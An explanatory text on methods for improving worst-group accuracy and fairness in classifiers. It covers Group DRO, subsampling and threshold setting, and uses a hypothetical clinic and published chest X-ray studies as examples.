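In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested how much the elaborate methods add. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They used Waterbirds, the celebrity photos, online comments to classify as toxic or not (CivilComments), and pairs of sentences to classify by whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither (MultiNLI). The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. For one column, they chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. For the other, they chose it by average accuracy, which requires no group labels.

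| Training method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 39 |
| Classes sampled equally | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 39 |
| Groups sampled equally | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 33 |
| Groups subsampled | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 39 |

Group labels in the training set added about 4 points to the best result achieved without them. Group labels in the validation set added 10 to 17 points, depending on the method. A clinic that can label only some of its patients by group should therefore start with those in the validation set.

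Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy and no other method passed 69.6%. On the other three datasets, subsampling was slightly better on average (82.2% against 81.3%). The shortcut in MultiNLI is that words such as "no" and "never" usually signal a contradiction, but only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs to remove a shortcut that affects few of them. Group DRO may have done better because it can shift weight more gently.

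Subsampling by class alone did worse than ordinary training, at 69.6%. At the clinic, it would keep all 5,000 ill patients and 5,000 of the 45,000 healthy ones, leaving about 100 of the 900 healthy B patients.

The methods also differ in how much they rely on early stopping and strong weight decay. When Idrissi and colleagues removed both, worst-group accuracy dropped by 12.0 points for equal sampling of groups and 10.3 for Group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. On Waterbirds, the best Group DRO model came after about 6 passes over the data and the best subsampled model after about 175. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO's weights stop changing and no longer favour any group.

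### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many datasets have no group labels for training. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method for such datasets, assumes that a briefly trained model makes most of its mistakes on the groups for which a shortcut fails. It trains a model for a few passes, collects the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times.

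Suppose the clinic's first model makes the same mistakes on its training patients as on new ones. It then misses 40 ill B patients and 490 ill A patients. If each missed patient appears 20 times in the second round, B's share of the ill patients rises from 2% to only 5.7%, because most of the missed patients are from A. The method works better when nearly all the mistakes come from one small group. It also repeats wrong diagnoses, because if an ill patient is recorded as healthy, a model that correctly flags the patient counts as mistaken.

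Another approach, SSA, trains a model on a small group-labelled set to predict the group of every training example, then uses the predictions for robust training. The predicted labels for a small group can be mostly wrong even when the model is 95% accurate overall, as in the clinic example.

Wang and colleagues use group labels only in the final step. After brief ordinary training, they measure how much closer each example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's. They split the data at the median of this measure and penalise differences in loss between the two halves. Examples that contradict the shortcut should mostly fall in the lower half. They then refit the last layer on group-labelled validation data. Much of the benefit on Waterbirds seems to come from this refitting. Across four versions of the first stage, worst-group accuracy differed by 12.2 points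 before refitting and by 1.25 points after.

Methods of this kind still need group labels to choose the number of passes, the weight decay and the number of repeats, because average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the worst group. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice loses 19.7 points when these choices rely on average accuracy. Without group labels, choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class is a reasonable fallback. Qiao and colleagues cite a large 2023 comparison by Yang and others in which this worked surprisingly well.

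To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, replace a network's last layer with 15 small classifiers and push them to rely on different features, in the hope that some will suit groups nobody has identified. Without group labels in training, this raised worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 94.1% on Waterbirds, but only from 75.6% to 76.8% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The more ordinary network used in an earlier benchmark had scored 41.7% on CheXpert, so stronger image augmentation and longer training may have helped far more there than the ensemble did. The researchers report choosing their settings by worst-group accuracy, so these results may still depend on some group labels.

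### Accuracy, average and labels compared

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. All rows except the last come from Qiao and colleagues, who took some of the figures from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels needed | Celebrity photos | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 46.9 / 95.3 | 74.9 / 98.1 | 55.6 / 92.1 | 65.9 / 82.8 |
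| Just Train Twice | Validation, to choose | 81.1 / 88.0 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 72.6 / 78.6 |
| Predicted groups (SSA) | Validation, to train and choose | 89.8 / 92.8 | 89.0 / 92.2 | 69.9 / 88.2 | 76.6 / 79.9 |
| Last layer refitted | Validation, to train and choose | 88.3 / 91.3 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| Qiao and colleagues | Validation, to train and choose | 87.0 / 90.9 | 92.9 / 94.9 | 71.7 / 85.9 | 78.5 / 79.8 |
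| Group DRO | Training and validation | 88.9 / 92.9 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 70.0 / 89.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Validation, to train and choose | 89.3 / – | 93.1 / – | 78.7 / – | – |

Methods that use group labels only in the validation set do about as well as Group DRO, which needs them in the training set too. Every method lowers average accuracy, with drops ranging from under 1 point to about 7. The gains are smaller than the first row suggests. Average-loss training has a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% on the celebrity photos in that row, but Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from it with careful tuning and a group-labelled validation set.

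The 2026 result of 78.7% on CivilComments is well ahead of the rest, but Wang and colleagues copied the competing figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in training may account for part of the lead. They also list XRM, which guesses the groups and runs Group DRO on the guesses, without using any group labels. It scored 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on the celebrity photos and 72.2% on CivilComments. If results like these hold on medical data, group labels would be needed mainly for testing.

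### A clinical test of copying the rare cases

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, tested a simpler remedy on hospital records. They copied only the positive cases of one underserved group, such as Black patients who died. Adding zero to 19 extra copies of each case gave them 20 training sets, and they trained a model on each. They set one decision threshold for the whole population and shortlisted the three models with the best balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. From these they picked the model with the best trade-off between missed cases and false alarms for the target group. The clinic would use that model only for that group, so each underserved group gets its own.

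The data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of US intensive-care records, and SEER, a US cancer registry. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from 14,681 training records. Of these, 13.5% were for patients who died, 70.6% were for White patients and 9.6% were for Black patients. The uncorrected model was 85% accurate overall but recognised only 60.9% of the deaths, compared with 87.6% of the survivals. Copying raised the share of positive cases recognised in underrepresented groups by up to 38%. For death in hospital and breast cancer survival, it reduced the ratio of the best-served group's recognition rate to the worst-served group's by 15% to 24%.

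Part of that gain may come from the model raising its scores for everyone in the group. If the clinic added 19 copies of each ill B patient, B would have 2,000 ill records and 900 healthy ones, so 69% of B's records would show illness, compared with 10% of A's. A model that can identify B patients from their scans would learn to treat belonging to B as a sign of illness. It would miss fewer ill B patients but give more healthy ones false alarms. Selecting the model on the original validation data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Afrose and colleagues also warn that their method assumes the data is equally noisy in every group and can't correct underdiagnosis.

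### Overfitting a tiny group

All these methods put a lot of weight on very few patients, and choosing between models adds to the risk of being misled by chance. Suppose the clinic compares 50 models on 20 ill B patients, and every model really misses 40% of such patients. If the results were independent, more than half the time the best-looking model would appear to miss three or fewer of the 20, or at most 15%. In practice the results are correlated because the models are tested on the same patients, so the effect is smaller, but the chosen model still tends to look better than it is. The clinic therefore needs other ill B patients for the final test. Qiao and colleagues found the same problem when they used one set both to reweight examples and to choose the model, so they split their validation data in half.

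### Groups that nobody recorded or that change

Group DRO protects only the groups labeled in its training data. If the clinic labels its patients only as A or B, older B patients could still have a far higher miss rate than the rest of B. In a comparison by Yang and others, cited by To and colleagues, no existing method clearly beat ordinary training when the test data contained kinds of examples absent from training.

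A group recorded in the training data can also look different when the model is used. Jo and colleagues rearranged the celebrity photos so that none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. When they refitted the last layer on training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. The change is more extreme than most clinics would see, but a hundred ill B patients from one hospital ward could easily differ from the next hundred.

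Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO by shifting each training example's features in the direction that raises the loss most, up to a distance proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. In the clinic, that distance would be seven times as large for ill B patients as for ill A patients, because the 100 records of ill B patients are a less reliable guide to future patients. Worst-group accuracy on the rearranged photos rose to 72.1%, still well below the 90.4% on the original photos.

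In a similar test on Waterbirds, with waterfowl in the rare training group and seabirds in the test group, Group DRO at first seemed more accurate than in the original test. This was because the original test labeled three landbird species as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original birds and 91.7% on the rearranged ones.

### Privacy in small groups

Training a model harder on a few people's records can make it easier to find out that those records were in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who can query the model uses its confidence on a person's record to guess whether that record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a hospital's records, a correct guess can reveal that the person was a patient there.

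*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the change one record makes to the model is proportional to 1/n_g, where n_g is the size of the record's group. Each record has more effect in a small group because it makes up a larger share of that group's data. On this estimate, a record from B would change the model 49 times as much as one from A. In experiments on six tabular datasets, such as credit and court records, it was also easier to infer whether a record had been in the training data if it came from a smaller group.

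Methods that improve fairness did not always increase this risk. A higher weight makes a record's trace stronger, but if the model then fits the group better, each record changes it less. The result therefore depends on the method, the model and the size of the group. Differential privacy reliably reduced the risk, but accuracy for some underrepresented groups fell almost to chance. The audit didn't include Group DRO or last-layer retraining. Refitting a last layer on a few dozen B patients might expose them more than usual. A clinic that plans to share its model should therefore run such an attack on B's records separately, because an average over all 50,000 patients would mostly measure the risk to A.

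## Setting thresholds and weighing the trade-offs

So far the clinic has used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. Changing it takes almost no computing and can affect who the model misses as much as any of the training methods can.

### The same scores, different misses

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so group B's 40% miss rate is compatible with a good AUROC or a poor one. Suppose the model flags 5% of healthy A patients, and that on some scale the scores of ill and healthy patients in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A's miss rate of 10% then implies an AUROC of 0.98. The table shows two ways B's 40% could arise. The model may separate ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups but give all B patients lower scores, or it may score healthy patients the same in both groups but score ill B patients too close to healthy ones.

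| For 100 ill and 900 healthy B patients | Good ranking, low scores | Poor ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Healthy patients flagged at the shared threshold | 3 | 45 |
| Healthy patients flagged at a threshold for B that misses only 10% | 45 | 242 |
| Extra false alarms for 30 more ill patients found | 42 | 197 |

If the model ranks B patients well, a lower threshold for B closes the gap without any retraining. The shared threshold was also much stricter for B, where a patient whose score is exactly at the threshold has a 79% chance of being ill, compared with 16% in A. If the ranking is poor, a lower threshold finds the same 30 patients but also raises nearly 200 false alarms, so B needs a better model.

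For race, real chest X-ray models seem closer to the case with good ranking. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, built 117 X-ray classifiers from nine pretrained networks and gave each a single threshold set to find 80% of cases overall. AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any classifier in either of two US hospitals. But the share of healthy X-rays flagged differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays in the first hospital and 6 in the second.

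Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more misses. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the typical classifier wrongly flagged 13% of the X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. It detected 50% of the cases in Hispanic patients and 70% of those in White patients. The gaps remained after pretraining on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and even a network with random parameters produced them.

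The result doesn't rule out moderate differences in ranking. In the first hospital, the median gap in AUROC was 0.060, and a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance. Ranking differed significantly by age for 64 of the 117 classifiers. Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps.

### Rare findings in two X-ray collections

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham and colleagues tested a change of thresholds on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese chest X-ray collection with 15 labels, and on a version of MIMIC-CXR with 40. The tail was the five rarest labels in the first and 13 of the rarest in the second. They trained the same type of network in five ways and gave each finding the threshold with the best F-score on validation data. The sixth variant reused the fifth one's scores and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. They chose each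 new threshold to find as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of the alerts correct.

The table shows the share of rare findings missed, overall and in the worst-served group by sex or race.

| Variant | VinDr-CXR: all | VinDr-CXR: worst sex | MIMIC-CXR: all | MIMIC-CXR: worst race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average loss | 66.5% | 70.5% | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| 2. Loss that plays down easy negatives | 55.1% | 55.7% | 86.4% | 96.5% |
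| 3. Variant 2 with effective-number weights | 61.4% | 61.3% | 85.1% | 96.4% |
| 4. Group DRO | 54.0% | 61.6% | 88.8% | 98.4% |
| 5. Variant 2 with a weight for each cell | 47.1% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
| 6. Variant 5 with new thresholds | 26.9% | 15.7% | 74.1% | 88.0% |

On MIMIC-CXR, the five training methods differed by less than four points overall, while the new thresholds lowered the miss rate by more than 12 points. New thresholds also helped the other variants. Variant 2 with new thresholds missed 73.1%, slightly fewer than variant 6, so the per-cell weights added nothing on this larger dataset. But the model still missed about three quarters of the rare findings because it ranked them badly. Its average precision on them was 0.067, compared with 0.558 on VinDr-CXR.

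The lower miss rates came with many more alerts. An alert here means one rare finding flagged on one X-ray.

| Threshold rule | VinDr-CXR: alerts per 100 X-rays | VinDr-CXR: missed | MIMIC-CXR: alerts per 100 X-rays | MIMIC-CXR: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F-score | 4.9 | 47.1% | 6.4 | 86.6% |
| At least 10% of alerts right | 18.2 | 31.3% | 7.1 | 81.1% |
| At least 5% of alerts right | 38.9 | 26.9% | 19.3 | 74.1% |

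On VinDr-CXR's 1,500 test X-rays, the second rule produces about 200 more alerts than the first and finds roughly nine more of the 56 rare cases. The third produces another 310 alerts and finds only two or three more cases, which few radiologists would accept. On MIMIC-CXR, the 10% rule finds roughly 160 more of the 2,889 cases with hardly any extra alerts, so the F-score thresholds were a poor choice.

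The VinDr-CXR figures are based on 3 to 19 cases per finding. Most of the improvement came from calcification (19 cases), interstitial lung disease (16) and consolidation (11). Results for pneumothorax (7) changed little. Atelectasis had only three cases, so one more or one fewer missed case would change its miss rate by 33 points. The 95% interval for the 26.9% figure runs from 8% to 40%.

The highest miss rate for either sex, 15.7%, is lower than the overall rate, probably because the comparison leaves out patients whose sex isn't recorded. Only 49% of the test images have usable information on sex, and 69% lack the patient's age. Pham and colleagues used only one type of network, and they present the work as a way of measuring who is missed. They leave clinicians to choose between the alert rates.

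### Three definitions of fairness

Whether a group's threshold is fair depends on what should be equal. Equal opportunity requires the same miss rate in every group, or in symbols

P(flagged | ill, group A) = P(flagged | ill, group B)

Equalised odds requires this and also the same false alarm rate:

P(flagged | healthy, group A) = P(flagged | healthy, group B)

Calibration within groups means that, of the people in each group who score 0.6, 60% are ill, and likewise for every other score. A doctor can then interpret a score the same way for patients from any group.

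All three sound reasonable, but they conflict when the illness is more common in one group. Suppose another clinic has 1,000 younger patients, 20% of them ill, and 1,000 older patients, 40% of them ill. Its model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. In both groups, 60% of the patients who score 0.6 are ill, as are 10% of those who score 0.1. The clinic flags everyone who scores 0.6.

| Patients | Score 0.6: ill / healthy | Score 0.1: ill / healthy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
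|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 120 / 80 | 80 / 720 | 40% | 10% |
| Older | 360 / 240 | 40 / 360 | 10% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated and treats patients with the same score the same way. Yet it misses four times as large a share of ill patients in the younger group as in the older group, and it gives healthy older patients four times as many false alarms as healthy younger ones. This happens because more people in the older group have the higher score, which puts more of its ill and healthy members above the threshold.

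Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that no method of scoring avoids the problem. They replace miss and false alarm rates with the average score of ill people, x, and of healthy people, y. If a share μ of a group is ill and the scores are calibrated, the group's scores must add up to its number of ill people:

μx + (1 − μ)y = μ, which gives y / (1 − x) = μ / (1 − μ)

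Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same μ, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the example, younger patients have x = 0.40 and y = 0.15, and older patients have x = 0.55 and y = 0.30. Kleinberg and colleagues show that groups with clearly different illness rates can't even approximately meet all the conditions unless prediction is nearly perfect.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was of this kind. Critics showed that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely to get high scores than White defendants who didn't. Defenders showed that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both findings can be true when the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

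The gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found may partly have the same cause. They compared patients of similar age with the same X-ray view, but didn't match the groups by how common each finding was. In the clinic with groups A and B, 10% of each group is ill, so the theorem doesn't rule out equal error rates.

### Separate thresholds in law and practice

Whether separate thresholds treat people more or less equally depends on calibration. If B's scores are too low, as in the case with good ranking, a lower threshold for B lets the clinic flag A and B patients at the same real risk. If the scores are calibrated, with separate thresholds the clinic examines one person and turns away another who is equally likely to be ill. The clinic should check what share of patients is ill at each score level in each group before it changes anything.

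In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on job tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban doesn't cover diagnosis, where general discrimination law applies and the position is less clear. EU law forbids treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin, including in healthcare, but lets member states take measures that compensate for disadvantages. The clinic could argue that patients from groups A and B with the same score aren't in the same position when the B patient is five times as likely to be ill, but it's uncertain how a court would respond.

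Separate thresholds also require the clinic to know each new patient's group for as long as it uses the model. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias has a deletion rule, so it seems to fit choosing the thresholds better than applying them. To apply them, the clinic would then need another legal ground, such as the one for medical diagnosis in EU data protection law.

Patients with no recorded group would still need a threshold, and a rule based on group membership can be wrong. Until 2021, the formulas that US laboratories commonly used to estimate kidney function raised the result for Black patients, which could delay their referral to a specialist or their addition to a transplant list. A task force of kidney specialists then recommended a formula without race. The clinic's estimate of the miss rate would also be rough. If it chose B's threshold so that the model missed 10 of its 100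 ill B patients, the real miss rate could be between about 6% and 17%.

Some of the benefit is available without group labels when the decision is made. Pham and colleagues used one threshold per finding for everyone and needed group labels only to choose the thresholds. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work in which separate thresholds for different X-ray views reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups.

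### Levelling down

Suppose the clinic must have equal miss rates for its younger and older patients. It could flag 600 of the 800 younger patients who score 0.1, or it could stop flagging 200 of the 600 older patients who score 0.6.

| Change | Effect on ill patients | Miss rate in both groups | Wrong decisions, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% and 10% | 440 |
| Flag more younger patients | 60 more found | 10% | 920 |
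| Flag fewer older patients | 120 more missed | 40% | 480 |

Software that looks for the most accurate solution with equal miss rates will select one that misses 120 more ill people, without helping younger patients. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from philosophy for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. They explain that accuracy falls least when a method reverses the decisions the model is least sure about, whichever group they occur in.

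Fairness methods often close the gap between groups partly by improving results for the worse-served group and partly by worsening them for the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this in example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Reports usually give only the size of the gap, so a user wouldn't see that the better-served group did worse.

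Fairness methods can also make a neural network worse for everybody. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of them on the celebrity photos, including oversampling, adversaries and penalties on unequal errors. All the existing methods lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the worse-served one. Once the network fits every training photo, a penalty on unequal training errors has nothing to correct. But anything that degrades the model tends to shrink the gap between the sexes, because random guessing satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

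A single number that combines performance and equality can rank models differently depending on the scale of the scores. Bhosale and colleagues divide a model's overall score by one plus the gap between its best-served and worst-served groups, so that a uniformly bad model can't look good. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with a score of 0.40 and a gap of 0.10 gets 0.36 and beats a model with a score of 0.30 and no gap, which gets 0.30. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same two models get 3.6 and 30, so the second ranks higher. Reporting each group's result is safer.

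Courts haven't always objected to levelling down. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. Mittelstadt and colleagues write that US equality law has repeatedly accepted levelling down, but that the position in EU law is more complicated.

### Minimum standards for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with a minimum rate that every group must reach. Serving the better-off group worse does not help meet this minimum, and is allowed only if another group cannot improve otherwise. On US census data, they used a separate threshold for each group and raised the minimum share of positive decisions step by step. The rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. Overall accuracy was lower than under the usual method for the same degree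 of equality.

Requiring the model to find a minimum share of ill patients isn't enough, since a model that flags everyone meets that requirement. The clinic could require the model to find at least 85% of ill patients in each group and to flag at most 10% of healthy ones. If the model ranks B's patients well, a threshold that finds 85% of the ill ones flags only 3% of the healthy ones. If it ranks them poorly, finding 85% means flagging 19% of the healthy ones, so no threshold meets both requirements, and the clinic shouldn't use the model for B until it has improved it. A rule requiring equal error rates across groups would have let the clinic pass by missing more of A's ill patients.

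Minimum standards have weaknesses too. Somebody has to pick the numbers, and a low minimum could let a large gap persist above it. Equality also matters more when a benefit is scarce. If the clinic's doctors can examine only a fixed number of people, each extra B patient flagged takes somebody else's place, and a lower detection rate in A may be the only way to help B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses but object to those that help nobody. They still recommend measuring gaps as a warning sign. The case for minimum standards is stronger for a diagnostic model, because finding one person's cancer doesn't usually prevent finding another's.

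### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Sometimes a trade-off is unavoidable, as when one threshold has to serve both groups or the scans show the illness less clearly in one group. It is also unavoidable when illness rates differ between the groups, because equalising error rates moves the thresholds away from those that produce the fewest mistakes.

Helping the worse-served group needn't make a model less accurate for the other if the model can treat the groups differently or gets more data from the worse-served one. Zietlow and colleagues added data by generating varied new photos. With 10,000 training images, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%, and average accuracy also rose slightly. But the gap between the sexes in the share of positive cases found widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who judged only by equal opportunity, which measures that gap, would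 have rejected a model that was more accurate for both sexes.

The data was divided into four cells by sex and label. With 160,000 images and extra generated photos for whichever cell was doing worst, accuracy in the worst cell rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Accuracy is also a poor way to judge a threshold when some errors are more serious than others. With good ranking, a lower threshold for B finds 30 more ill patients and adds 42 false alarms, so the clinic makes 12 more mistakes. The change is still worthwhile if a missed illness is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With poor ranking, a missed illness would have to be more than about 6.6 times as bad.

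In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the largest study of the question in medical imaging, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, using six training methods and many settings. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, their miss rates differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO, and a method that trains the network not to encode the patient's group, closed this gap with about the same AUROC.

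But other measures got worse. For one task, identifying X-rays with no finding, the models with the most equal error rates had the largest differences in calibration between groups, as expected from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. These models also had lower average precision and F-scores. So a claim of "no loss of performance" can hold for AUROC but not for the measures a doctor relies on when reading a score.

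### At a new hospital

A model that serves groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from five other collections, for 16 combinations of task and patient trait. Models with a higher AUROC on the original data consistently had a higher AUROC on the new data, but fairness didn't carry over as reliably. For detecting fluid around the lungs, models with smaller age gaps on the original data also had smaller gaps on the new data (a correlation of 0.98). But the correlation was weak in three of the 16 combinations and negative in five, meaning that models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data.

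For example, one model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding wrongly cleared ill men and ill women there at nearly the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer who can see only their own hospital's data can choose the model whose features reveal least about a patient's age, sex or race. Across 42 comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that this led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the developer's own. This makes sense if models had used those traits as shortcuts that didn't hold in the new hospital. But this approach would be a mistake for illnesses where the trait matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer.

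A threshold can stop working when a model moves to a new site, even if the model still ranks patients well. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models found more than 85% of cases in most tests at outside sites, but some lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly identify as healthy. Different scanners or different patients can shift all the scores. In the earlier example, a scan with a pattern five times as common in ill patients scored 0.36 at a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. At a hospital where 2% are ill, the same scan means a 9% risk, but the model would still score it 0.36.

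Pooling data from several hospitals can also make comparisons between groups misleading. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested all their patients together, AUROC differed significantly between racial groups for 40 of the 117 classifiers, but when they tested each hospital separately, it differed significantly for none. The hospitals had different proportions of each group, so part of the apparent difference between groups was a difference between hospitals.

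A hospital that buys the clinic's model should therefore check calibration and set the thresholds on its own patients. It can run the model in the background, without showing doctors the scores, and later compare the scores with the diagnoses. If it sees 5,000 patients a year in the clinic's proportions, only ten of them will be ill B patients. Until it has data on more of them, it could use a low threshold for everyone, accept the extra false alarms, and raise the threshold only when the results for B support doing so.
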